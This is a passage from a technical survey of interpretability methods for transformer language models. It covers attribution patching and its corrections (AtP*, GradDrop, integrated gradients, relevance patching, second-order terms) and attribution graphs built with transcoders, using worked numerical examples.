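False negatives are harder to deal with, because if a component has a large effect but a low estimate, the researcher never patches it and has no sign that anything is missing. Suppose nine of the ten most important neurons rank in the top 20 by estimate, but the tenth ranks 3,000th. Finding the nine takes 20 exact patches, and finding the tenth takes another 2,980. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) warns that the linear approximation can cause edge attribution patching to miss critical interactions between components.

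Kramár and colleagues limit this risk without patching everything. They set aside the components with the highest estimates (1,024 in their examples) and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. They use these differences to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect they could have missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up.

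Checking the components with the highest estimates is not always the best use of exact patches. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total estimation error in a GPT-2 example, and that components with large effects do not necessarily have large errors. Checking the highest estimates was still a strong baseline in their experiments, but they improved on it by also using some of the exact patches to correct the estimates they had not checked.

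Syed and colleagues suggest using edge attribution patching to discard the lowest-scoring edges, then running ACDC on the rest. On the documentation task, this combination recovered the published circuit better than edge attribution patching alone. But ACDC can only remove edges, so it cannot restore an important edge that the first step discarded.

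## Where gradient estimates go wrong and how they are corrected

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient is constant between an activation's old and new values. This assumption fails badly in two situations. In saturation, the gradient is close to zero at the old value but large further along. In cancellation, a component raises the score by one route and lowers it by another, so a small error in either estimate is large relative to their small total. Both can cause false negatives, which checking only the highest estimates will miss.

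### Saturation

An attention head computes a score for each position from the query and that position's key, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid function:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the position's score minus a constant that depends on the other positions. Suppose a patch lowers s from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, so the head almost stops attending to that position. But the curve is nearly flat at s = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, and multiplying that slope by −8 gives almost no change.

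| Method | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Exact patch | −0.878 |
| Gradient at the start | −0.020 |
| Gradient and second derivative at the start | −0.098 |
| Average of four gradients along the path | −0.890 |

The second derivative helps little because the curve hardly bends at s = 6 either. The last row uses the slopes at 5, 3, 1 and −1, the midpoints of four equal steps. Two of these points lie on the steep part of the curve, which the other estimates don't sample.

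The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the direction of the patch. At s = −2 the slope is 0.105, so the estimate for the reverse patch, from −2 to 6, is 0.840, close to the true 0.878. The same pair of prompts can therefore give a good estimate for denoising and a useless one for noising, or the other way round.

### Cancellation

A small error in estimating one effect can cause a large error in the total when two effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head directly adds 1.00 to the score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.90, so the total effect is 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the MLP's response by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Patrawala and colleagues found layers in several model families that partly erase what earlier layers wrote, which makes this kind of error possible.

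### AtP*: one correction for each error

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, corrects for both saturation and cancellation. To correct for saturation, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it. To estimate the effect of a new query, they combine it with the old keys, calculate the resulting attention weights, and multiply the change in these weights by the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. In the example above, the exact change in weight is −0.878. If each unit of attention to that position adds 2 to the score, the estimate becomes −1.76 instead of −0.04.

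Keys are harder to correct, because recomputing the softmax separately for every key would take computation that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. But when one key changes, the weights on all other positions keep their proportions to one another, so the sigmoid formula gives every new weight directly. Correcting all queries and keys then takes less computation than two forward passes. The corrections fix only the softmax that directly follows the patched query or key, so a saturated function in a later layer still distorts the estimate.

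GradDrop corrects for cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes every route through the layer. The score is the sum of the absolute estimates from all the passes, divided by the number of layers minus 1. If the head above is in a 24-layer model, dropping the MLP's layer leaves only the direct effect, 1.00. Dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 22 passes gives 0.01. The score is 1.22/23 = 0.053, about half the true effect, whereas the uncorrected estimate was a tenth of it. The score is still not an accurate effect size, but the head is now much less likely to rank below unimportant ones.

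Kramár and colleagues tested both corrections on Pythia-12B with a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country, taking the replacement values from a prompt about Beijing. Attribution patching ranked many components far too low. Many of these were queries and keys whose patches changed attention considerably, and recomputing the softmax fixed most of these errors. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three most badly underestimated neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

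Cancellation tends to depend on which prompts are used, so averaging over many pairs reduces it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. Over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They measure each neuron after its nonlinear function, where the gradient estimate is better because it passes through one fewer nonlinearity. An exact patch has the same effect before or after this function.

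Neither correction rules out false negatives, so Kramár and colleagues also use their patches of random subsets to limit the largest effect they could have missed. For each low-ranked component, let D be the difference in average effect between the subsets with and without it, and let s be the standard error of D. To test whether the component's true effect could be as large as θ, they compute

t = (θ − |D|) / s

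If D is 0.02, s is 0.01 and θ is 0.05, then t is 3, and a true effect of 0.05 would produce a difference this small only about 0.1% of the time. The limit is the smallest θ that can be ruled out for all low-ranked components at a given confidence level, such as 99%. Interactions between components bias D in proportion to the share of components in each subset, so smaller subsets reduce this bias.

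Kramár and colleagues judged AtP* by how quickly it helps find the components with the largest effects. They did not test how closely its estimates match the exact values, and they used only Pythia models.

### Averaging gradients along the path

The four-gradient estimate in the sigmoid example is a simple case of integrated gradients. With a as the current activation and δ as the change, the method computes

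δ · (average of ∇M(a + αδ) for α from 0 to 1)

where M is the output score. If only one component moves along this path, the result is exactly the effect of patching it, provided that the average uses enough points. This removes the error from saturation wherever in the model it arises. It also removes most of the advantage of a gradient method, because each component needs its own series of forward and backward passes.

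EAP-IG applies integrated gradients to edge attribution patching without computing a separate path for each component. As *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes it, EAP-IG moves all components from their clean to their corrupted values together, and each point on this shared path provides gradients for every edge. Ten points therefore take ten forward and backward passes for the whole model. But each component's gradient then reflects the changes in all the others, so the result no longer estimates the effect of a single patch.

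Two small examples show the difference. In both, components A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the first, the output is AB, a smooth version of AND. In the second, it is A + B − AB, a smooth version of OR.

| Output | Exact patch of A alone | Attribution patching | All components moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A × B | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| A + B − AB | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

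In both examples, attribution patching matches the exact patch because the output is linear in A when B is fixed. The shared path instead divides the total change of −1 equally between A and B. For OR, this reveals two redundant components that patching one component at a time misses. EAP-IG and exact patching measure different things, so a disagreement between them is not necessarily an error.

### Attention that repairs itself

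A redundant pair can also arise inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that splits its attention equally between two positions with the same value. If a patch lowers one position's score, the softmax moves the weight to the other and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if both scores fall.

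They prove that the gradient nearly vanishes in such cases. Let s_j be the attention weight on position j and g_j the rate at which the output score z rises with that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score a_j is

∂z/∂a_j = s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the values of g are 1, 1 and 0. The gradient with respect to the first position's score is 0.495 × 0.01 = 0.005. If the second position had g = 0 instead, the gradient would be 0.495 × 0.505 = 0.25. Saturation does not explain the smaller gradient, because the first position's weight is the same in both cases and far from the flat ends of the sigmoid. Recomputing the softmax, as AtP* does, would not help, because the exact effect of changing one score is also close to zero.

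GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), a method from Edin and colleagues, is designed to measure what would happen if several attention scores changed together. It changes only the backward pass, in three ways. First, it calculates the gradient of the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the attention weights. At a temperature of 2, the third weight in the example rises from 0.01 to about 0.066, so its different value contributes more and the gradient no longer vanishes. Second, GIM treats the scale factor of layer normalisation as a constant, which removes the compensation that Rushing and Nanda found there. Third, it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals that depend on the same input.

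The gradient estimate is halved because it counts the effect twice. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product is 20x². At x = 3 the product is 180 and the gradient is 120, so the estimated effect of setting x to zero is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change of 180. Halving corrects this estimate exactly, but only when the replacement value is zero. If x moves from 3 to 1, the true change is 160, while the ordinary estimate is 240 and the halved estimate is 120.

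Edin and colleagues chose the temperature correction by trying out techniques rather than deriving it from the formula. They report that this self-repair in attention occurred in all the models and inputs they tested. But a method designed to estimate joint effects should be worse at predicting the effects of single patches, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* found that GIM was. On 12 of 13 tasks, GIM's errors on the five heads with the largest effects were significantly larger than those of plain attribution patching.

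### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass more thoroughly. Relevance patching still multiplies the change in an activation by a coefficient from a single backward pass, but the coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older method that traces an output back through a network and is designed to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer. In a transformer, most of its rules amount to holding part of a nonlinear operation constant.

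| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Hold the scale factor constant |
| GELU, x × Φ(x) | Hold Φ(x) constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Product of two signals | Halve the gradient |

GPT-2's neurons use the nonlinear function GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If a patch raises a neuron's input from −1 to 2, its output rises from −0.16 to 1.95, a change of 2.11. GELU's slope at −1 is −0.083, so the gradient estimate is 3 × (−0.083) = −0.25, which has the wrong sign. Holding Φ constant at Φ(−1) = 0.159 gives an estimate of 3 × 0.159 = 0.48, which has the right sign but is less than a quarter of the true change.

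Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had already found that attribution patching works poorly. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Correlation does not measure whether the estimates are the right size, since estimates all half as large as the true effects would still have a correlation of 1.

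Because the attention rule holds the attention weights constant, it misses every effect that works by changing them. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries and thereby their attention, and the rule would attribute nothing to that route. Edin and colleagues criticise earlier relevance methods for the same reason, and their softmax correction keeps the gradient through the attention weights.

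Relevance patching also compares well with integrated gradients for choosing a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both to rank components of Llama 3.1 8B by their role in subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are". Relevance patching used one backward pass and integrated gradients used ten. To test the faithfulness of the top-ranked components, they mean-ablated all the other components. They then ablated the top-ranked components instead, to check that little of the logit difference remained. With relevance patching, about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. It did better than integrated gradients for almost every type of component, though not for learned features of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients suffers from noise in deep models and from using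 too few points to approximate the average.

### Adding the second-order term

*When Attribution Patching Lies* keeps the ordinary gradient and adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, so the corrected estimate is

∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For a head with 64 outputs, the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives) has 4,096 entries, but the formula needs only the product Hδ. A second backward pass computes this product by differentiating ∇M · δ. The remaining error is at most proportional to the cube of the size of δ if the second derivatives change smoothly along the path.

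The same term also provides a warning sign, the reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

When R is small, the correction is small compared with the estimate. When R is near 1, the correction could double the estimate or cancel it. In the sigmoid example, R is 0.0785/0.0197, or about 4. The actual error is more than 40 times the estimate, so R greatly underestimates the error, but it is high enough to flag the component.

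On 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a threshold of R = 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, and about 18 large errors per 1,000 components were missed. Correcting only the flagged components can still save much of the computation. On GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation, but in three other models, a threshold of 0.3 reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

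The paper also tests a correction that needs less compute, using the curvature of the patched neuron's own nonlinear function. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large and almost unrelated to this local curvature, with a correlation of 0.04. Corrections based on the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The paper concludes that the error comes mainly from how later layers respond to the patch. But its local estimate, ½ f″(z)δ² for a neuron with input z and function f, leaves out the gradient that multiplies this term under the chain rule. This gradient varies between neurons, so omitting it could explain part of both the difference in size and the low correlation.

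Another of its results is consistent with Kramár and colleagues' advice on where to measure neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for neurons measured before their nonlinear function and 4.3% for neurons measured after it. The second-order correction reduced these errors to 11.7% and 4.0%, respectively. Measuring after the nonlinear function therefore helped more than the correction did, and it requires no extra computation.

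A single second-order step can fail when the patch is large. The multi-step variant divides δ into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and second-order term at the start of each, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². In the sigmoid example, four steps give −0.949, much closer to the true −0.878 than the −0.098 from a single step. The four midpoint gradients came even closer with half as many backward passes.

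The table compares the methods on attention heads in real models. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Five second-order steps and ten points of integrated gradients both take ten backward passes per head. Unlike EAP-IG, integrated gradients here moves one head at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients |
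|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |

With equal compute, the five-step method was significantly better on two of nine tasks and not reliably different on the other seven. On Pythia-410M, one second-order step more than doubled the error, but the paper claims that the five-step method was more accurate than integrated gradients with 3.5 times less compute. That claim compares the five-step error of 18.03% with 18.47% for integrated gradients with 35 points. Integrated gradients with only 10 points had an error of 17.26%, so the claim holds only against the worse of the two runs.

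It is also odd that using more points made integrated gradients worse, because in theory its estimate for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. This result, and the errors of about 40% that every method left on facts in Gemma-2-2B, suggest that the linear approximation is not the only reason the estimates differ from the measured effects.

The paper reports smaller improvements for AtP* than for its own method. But it describes AtP*'s first step as linearising the backward pass of the softmax, whereas Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax itself, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original AtP*.

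Better estimates can change which heads a researcher examines. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small ranked 7th by exact effect on the sentences about Mary and John, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th. The tests covered models with up to 9 billion parameters, and the paper mostly leaves changes to several tokens at once for future work.

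### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

The corrections so far use the model's equations to identify where the gradient goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the errors on a few components and look for a pattern. Their method, Guided-AP, has one version for a single prompt and another for many prompts.

On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Guided-AP sorts the components of a layer by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and runs exact patches on a small random sample from each group. It then adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. For example, if five sampled neurons have errors of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, the median is 0.05, and an unchecked estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.15. Adding the mean error, 0.21, would distort the unchecked estimates because of one unusual neuron. Guided-AP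 uses the rest of its budget for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MLP neurons with 256 exact patches per layer. They compared it with using the same running time to verify only the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% lower on sentences like the one about Mary and John, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on facts. In Qwen3-32B, it was 14% to 18% lower. The sample has to be representative, because the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings when they took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead.

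A component's estimate tends to have similar errors across prompts. Guided-AP measures some of these errors on a set of calibration prompts, then adds each component's mean error to its average estimate on new prompts, which need no exact patches. On facts, this reduced the error in the average effects of attention heads by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These reductions are much larger than the 26% for single prompts, partly because they are measured against uncorrected averages rather than an alternative that uses as much compute. The calibration patches also take compute, so they are worthwhile only in long analyses.

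This version can also increase the error. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 reduces its size to 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 increases it to 0.15. On the sentences with names, the correction increased the error of the averages in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. Zhang and colleagues say the likely cause is selection bias, because they took their calibration patches where the estimates were largest. They found no clear improvement in the averages for subject–verb agreement in either model. The lower errors also did not reliably help identify the ten components with the largest effects, which were already easy to find on single prompts.

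Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates of single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit. *When Attribution Patching Lies* likewise leaves tests of a circuit's completeness and minimality to other methods. In the OR example, even a perfectly accurate method would give A and B a score of 0, and a researcher who left both out of the circuit would remove the whole behaviour.

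## Attribution graphs: tracing influence with parts of the model frozen

Gradient estimates are exact in a linear model, and researchers can make most of a transformer linear on a single prompt by freezing its nonlinear operations at the values they took on that prompt. Relevance patching uses this to score each component's effect on the output. An attribution graph also records how strongly components influence one another, so researchers can follow a chain of steps from the prompt to the answer. These influences are exact only in the frozen model, so researchers have to check them against the original model.

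### Learned features as components

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of learned vectors:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The vectors d stay the same for every input. The autoencoder computes the numbers f from x, and its training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any one input. Each vector and its number make up a feature, which ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as a plural noun. The difference between x and the sum is the reconstruction error.

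Marks and colleagues built "sparse feature circuits" from these features. As Arora and colleagues describe the method, it uses pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should be followed by "are" and "is". It scores each feature with integrated gradients and keeps the highest-scoring features as the circuit. The circuit can also include reconstruction errors that score high enough, although nobody knows what these errors represent.

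To test a circuit's faithfulness, they use the average logit difference m and subtract what remains when every candidate component is ablated:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Suppose m is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with every candidate component mean-ablated, and 3.8 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.94. Ablating only the circuit should give a score near 0.

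A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features but doesn't split up the computation that produced it. MLPs still sit between features in different layers, so one feature influences another through nonlinear neurons. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e and a decoder vector d. If the dot product of e with the residual stream x exceeds a threshold, the feature's activation a equals that product and the feature adds a × d to the output. Otherwise it adds nothing.

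### The influence of one feature on another

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, only attention and normalisation are nonlinear on the way from one feature to the next. If the attention weights keep their values from the prompt, a head's output is a fixed linear function of the residual stream. Fixing the scale factor of each normalisation makes that step linear too. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the influence of a source feature s on a target feature t as a product of the source's decoder, a matrix J and the target's encoder. Multiplied by the source's activation, this gives

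A(s → t) = a_s × d_sᵀ J e_t

where J adds up all routes from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

The numbers in this example are invented. A "Dallas" feature at an early token has an activation of 2 and writes along (1, 0). A head attends from the last token to the early one with a weight of 0.5 and otherwise passes the vector on unchanged. A "Texas" feature at the last token reads along (3, 1) and writes along (0, 2), and the logit of "Austin" reads along (0.5, 1).

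| Edge | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 2 × 0.5 × (1 × 3 + 0 × 1) | 3 |
| Texas → Austin | 3 × (0 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) | 6 |
| Dallas → Austin | 2 × 0.5 × (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1) | 0.5 |

The edges into a node add up to its input. The "Texas" feature therefore has an activation of 3, and the logit is 6.5.

One backward pass from a target gives the gradient at every earlier point in the model. Multiplying these gradients by the decoder vectors and activations of the earlier features gives all edges into that target. Each target needs its own backward pass, whereas attribution patching needs only one because its only target is the output score.

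### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build on Dunefsky and colleagues' earlier work with transcoders. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The edge formula therefore sums a feature's contributions from every layer it writes to before the target.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, produce shorter graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated other Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced this path to features in the first layer. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph omits. If these features also reinforce each other in the original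 model, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

Replacing all MLPs with the transcoder produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Their largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

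A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor substitute for the original, so researchers adapt it to each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add a constant equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors. The resulting local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. The added constants guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

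The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the added constants (called error nodes) and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there. With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into its target. If A is the resulting matrix, then

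B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length. In the example, the "Texas" feature supplies 6/6.5 = 0.92 of the input to "Austin" and the "Dallas" feature supplies 0.08 directly. All the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas", so the total influence of "Dallas" on the answer is 0.08 + 1 × 0.92 = 1. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

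Two scores measure how much an unpruned graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that travels only through features. The completeness score is more lenient and measures the share of input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. On one prompt about patent examiners, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. Later gains have been smaller. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 over 100 prompts by letting the layers share one budget of 360 active features per token instead of fixing a number for each layer.

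### Testing a graph in the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and testing it requires intervening in that model. Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation, calculate how this changes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, and hold those outputs at the new values. Later layers then run as usual, except that attention patterns stay frozen.

Part of this test cannot fail, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same fixed weights that produced the edge. If the graph contains the chain "Dallas", "Texas", "Austin", suppressing "Dallas" will almost certainly lower "Texas", whatever the original model does. The informative result is the effect on later steps and on the answer. The researchers also often have to push features to a negative multiple of their normal value to change the answer,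 and they usually report the range of layers where the effect was largest. Both choices make a positive result easier to get.

In a broader check that didn't rely on hand-picked features, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the similarity declined over further layers, so short steps in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

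*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have found the answer in two steps, by way of Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin", and a more direct path that bypassed Texas.

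They grouped related features by hand, then suppressed one group at a time. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, activity in the "Texas" group fell, the group that promotes capitals in general hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals led the model to give answers that were not capitals.

Next, they took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". This is activation patching with features as the components. It is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step because the procedure does not guarantee the new answer. The result shows that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, but not how much the shortcut contributes in an ordinary run. Similar swaps with places that are not US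 states sometimes needed a much stronger intervention.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and its errors leave gaps in every graph. Arora and colleagues argue that both problems can be avoided, because circuits of ordinary neurons can be just as small. They used the subject-verb agreement task of Marks and colleagues, which has four sentence types. In the harder types, another noun comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They chose circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of prompts per type and tested them on 40 others.

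Earlier comparisons had treated each number in an MLP's output as a neuron, but the MLP's output matrix mixes the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Relevance patching removed this difference, with a circuit of about 200 neurons. Neurons also did well when they were selected without paired prompts.

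Arora and colleagues then scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons. Freezing the MLPs between two neurons gave the best results, because each edge then measured only direct influence. This method reached over 80% faithfulness but needed about 100,000 edges, far too many for a person to read.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched those of Lindsey and colleagues, and changing the activations of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. The two studies agree despite using different models and different kinds of component, but the researchers knew the earlier result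 when they picked the 23 neurons and chose a separate steering strength for each group.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did better than neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero and never tried the same tracing method on all the neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports Arora and colleagues with results from replacement models that keep only the top neurons in each MLP. Transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs about as well as neurons with a learned linear correction did, but they distorted the model's predictions substantially more than any of the neuron versions. A small circuit is therefore not by itself evidence that learned features are the right components, though none of this makes individual neurons easy to interpret.

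### Explaining where the model attends

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects in a graph are exact but leave out a feature's influence on attention patterns. In the invented example, halving the "Dallas" activation halves the logit to 3.25 if the attention weight stays at 0.5. But if the head attends to the early token because of that feature, the weight might also drop, say to 0.1, and the logit would then be 0.65.

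For some prompts, the model's whole task is to choose where to attend. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty with multiple-choice questions, where the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options.

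Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting up a head's attention score for two positions. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + bias and error terms

where i runs over the features at the position that attends, j over those at the position it attends to, v is a feature's vector, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. For example, two features with activations of 2 and 3 and a weight of 0.5 between them add 3 to the score.

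They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. The number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features, so they use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer, which limits each edge to one layer. This sacrifices exact linearity, because influence passes through the original MLPs again.

In the sentence about Aunt Sally, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted typical names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect, but on less than half as many when they froze the attention of the others, which suggests that later heads compensate here too.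 In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the right option, and the researchers confirmed its role by suppressing it there and adding it to a wrong option.

The method explains a score but not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all other positions. A feature can increase the attention on one word by lowering the score of another, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such cases by hand. There are also many feature pairs, since a hundred features at each position give 10,000 terms per head.

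A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses the same decomposition to study induction heads that accept loose matches, such as a word and its translation. In one poem, one of these heads attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Neuronpedia, a public site for viewing graphs, lists the feature pairs that contribute most to the attention of some learned attention features.

Another option is to simplify the attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The simpler graphs describe the retrained model, which may not solve the tasks the same way as the original.

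### Missing parts and single prompts

Error nodes are most common on unusual text, where an explanation would be most useful. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, even if their inactivity determines the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them, so they do not appear in the graph for a question about Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that question with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". A matched prompt is useful here for the same reason as in activation patching.

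Each graph describes one prompt, and graphs for similar prompts can be hard to combine. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have even more specialised features. Grouping features by hand hides this variation within one graph but does not show which groups will recur in another. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that transcoders compute in a different form from the original network, so their features are hard to relate to the original network's weights.

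## Reading structure directly from the weights

Weight-based methods analyze the model's parameters, so they need neither a transcoder nor a prompt. But a single weight means little on its own. For example, an entry in a head's value matrix only gives how strongly one of 768 unlabelled numbers affects one of 64 others. Researchers therefore multiply matrices together until the product links things they can name, such as two tokens or two heads.

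### The QK and OV circuits

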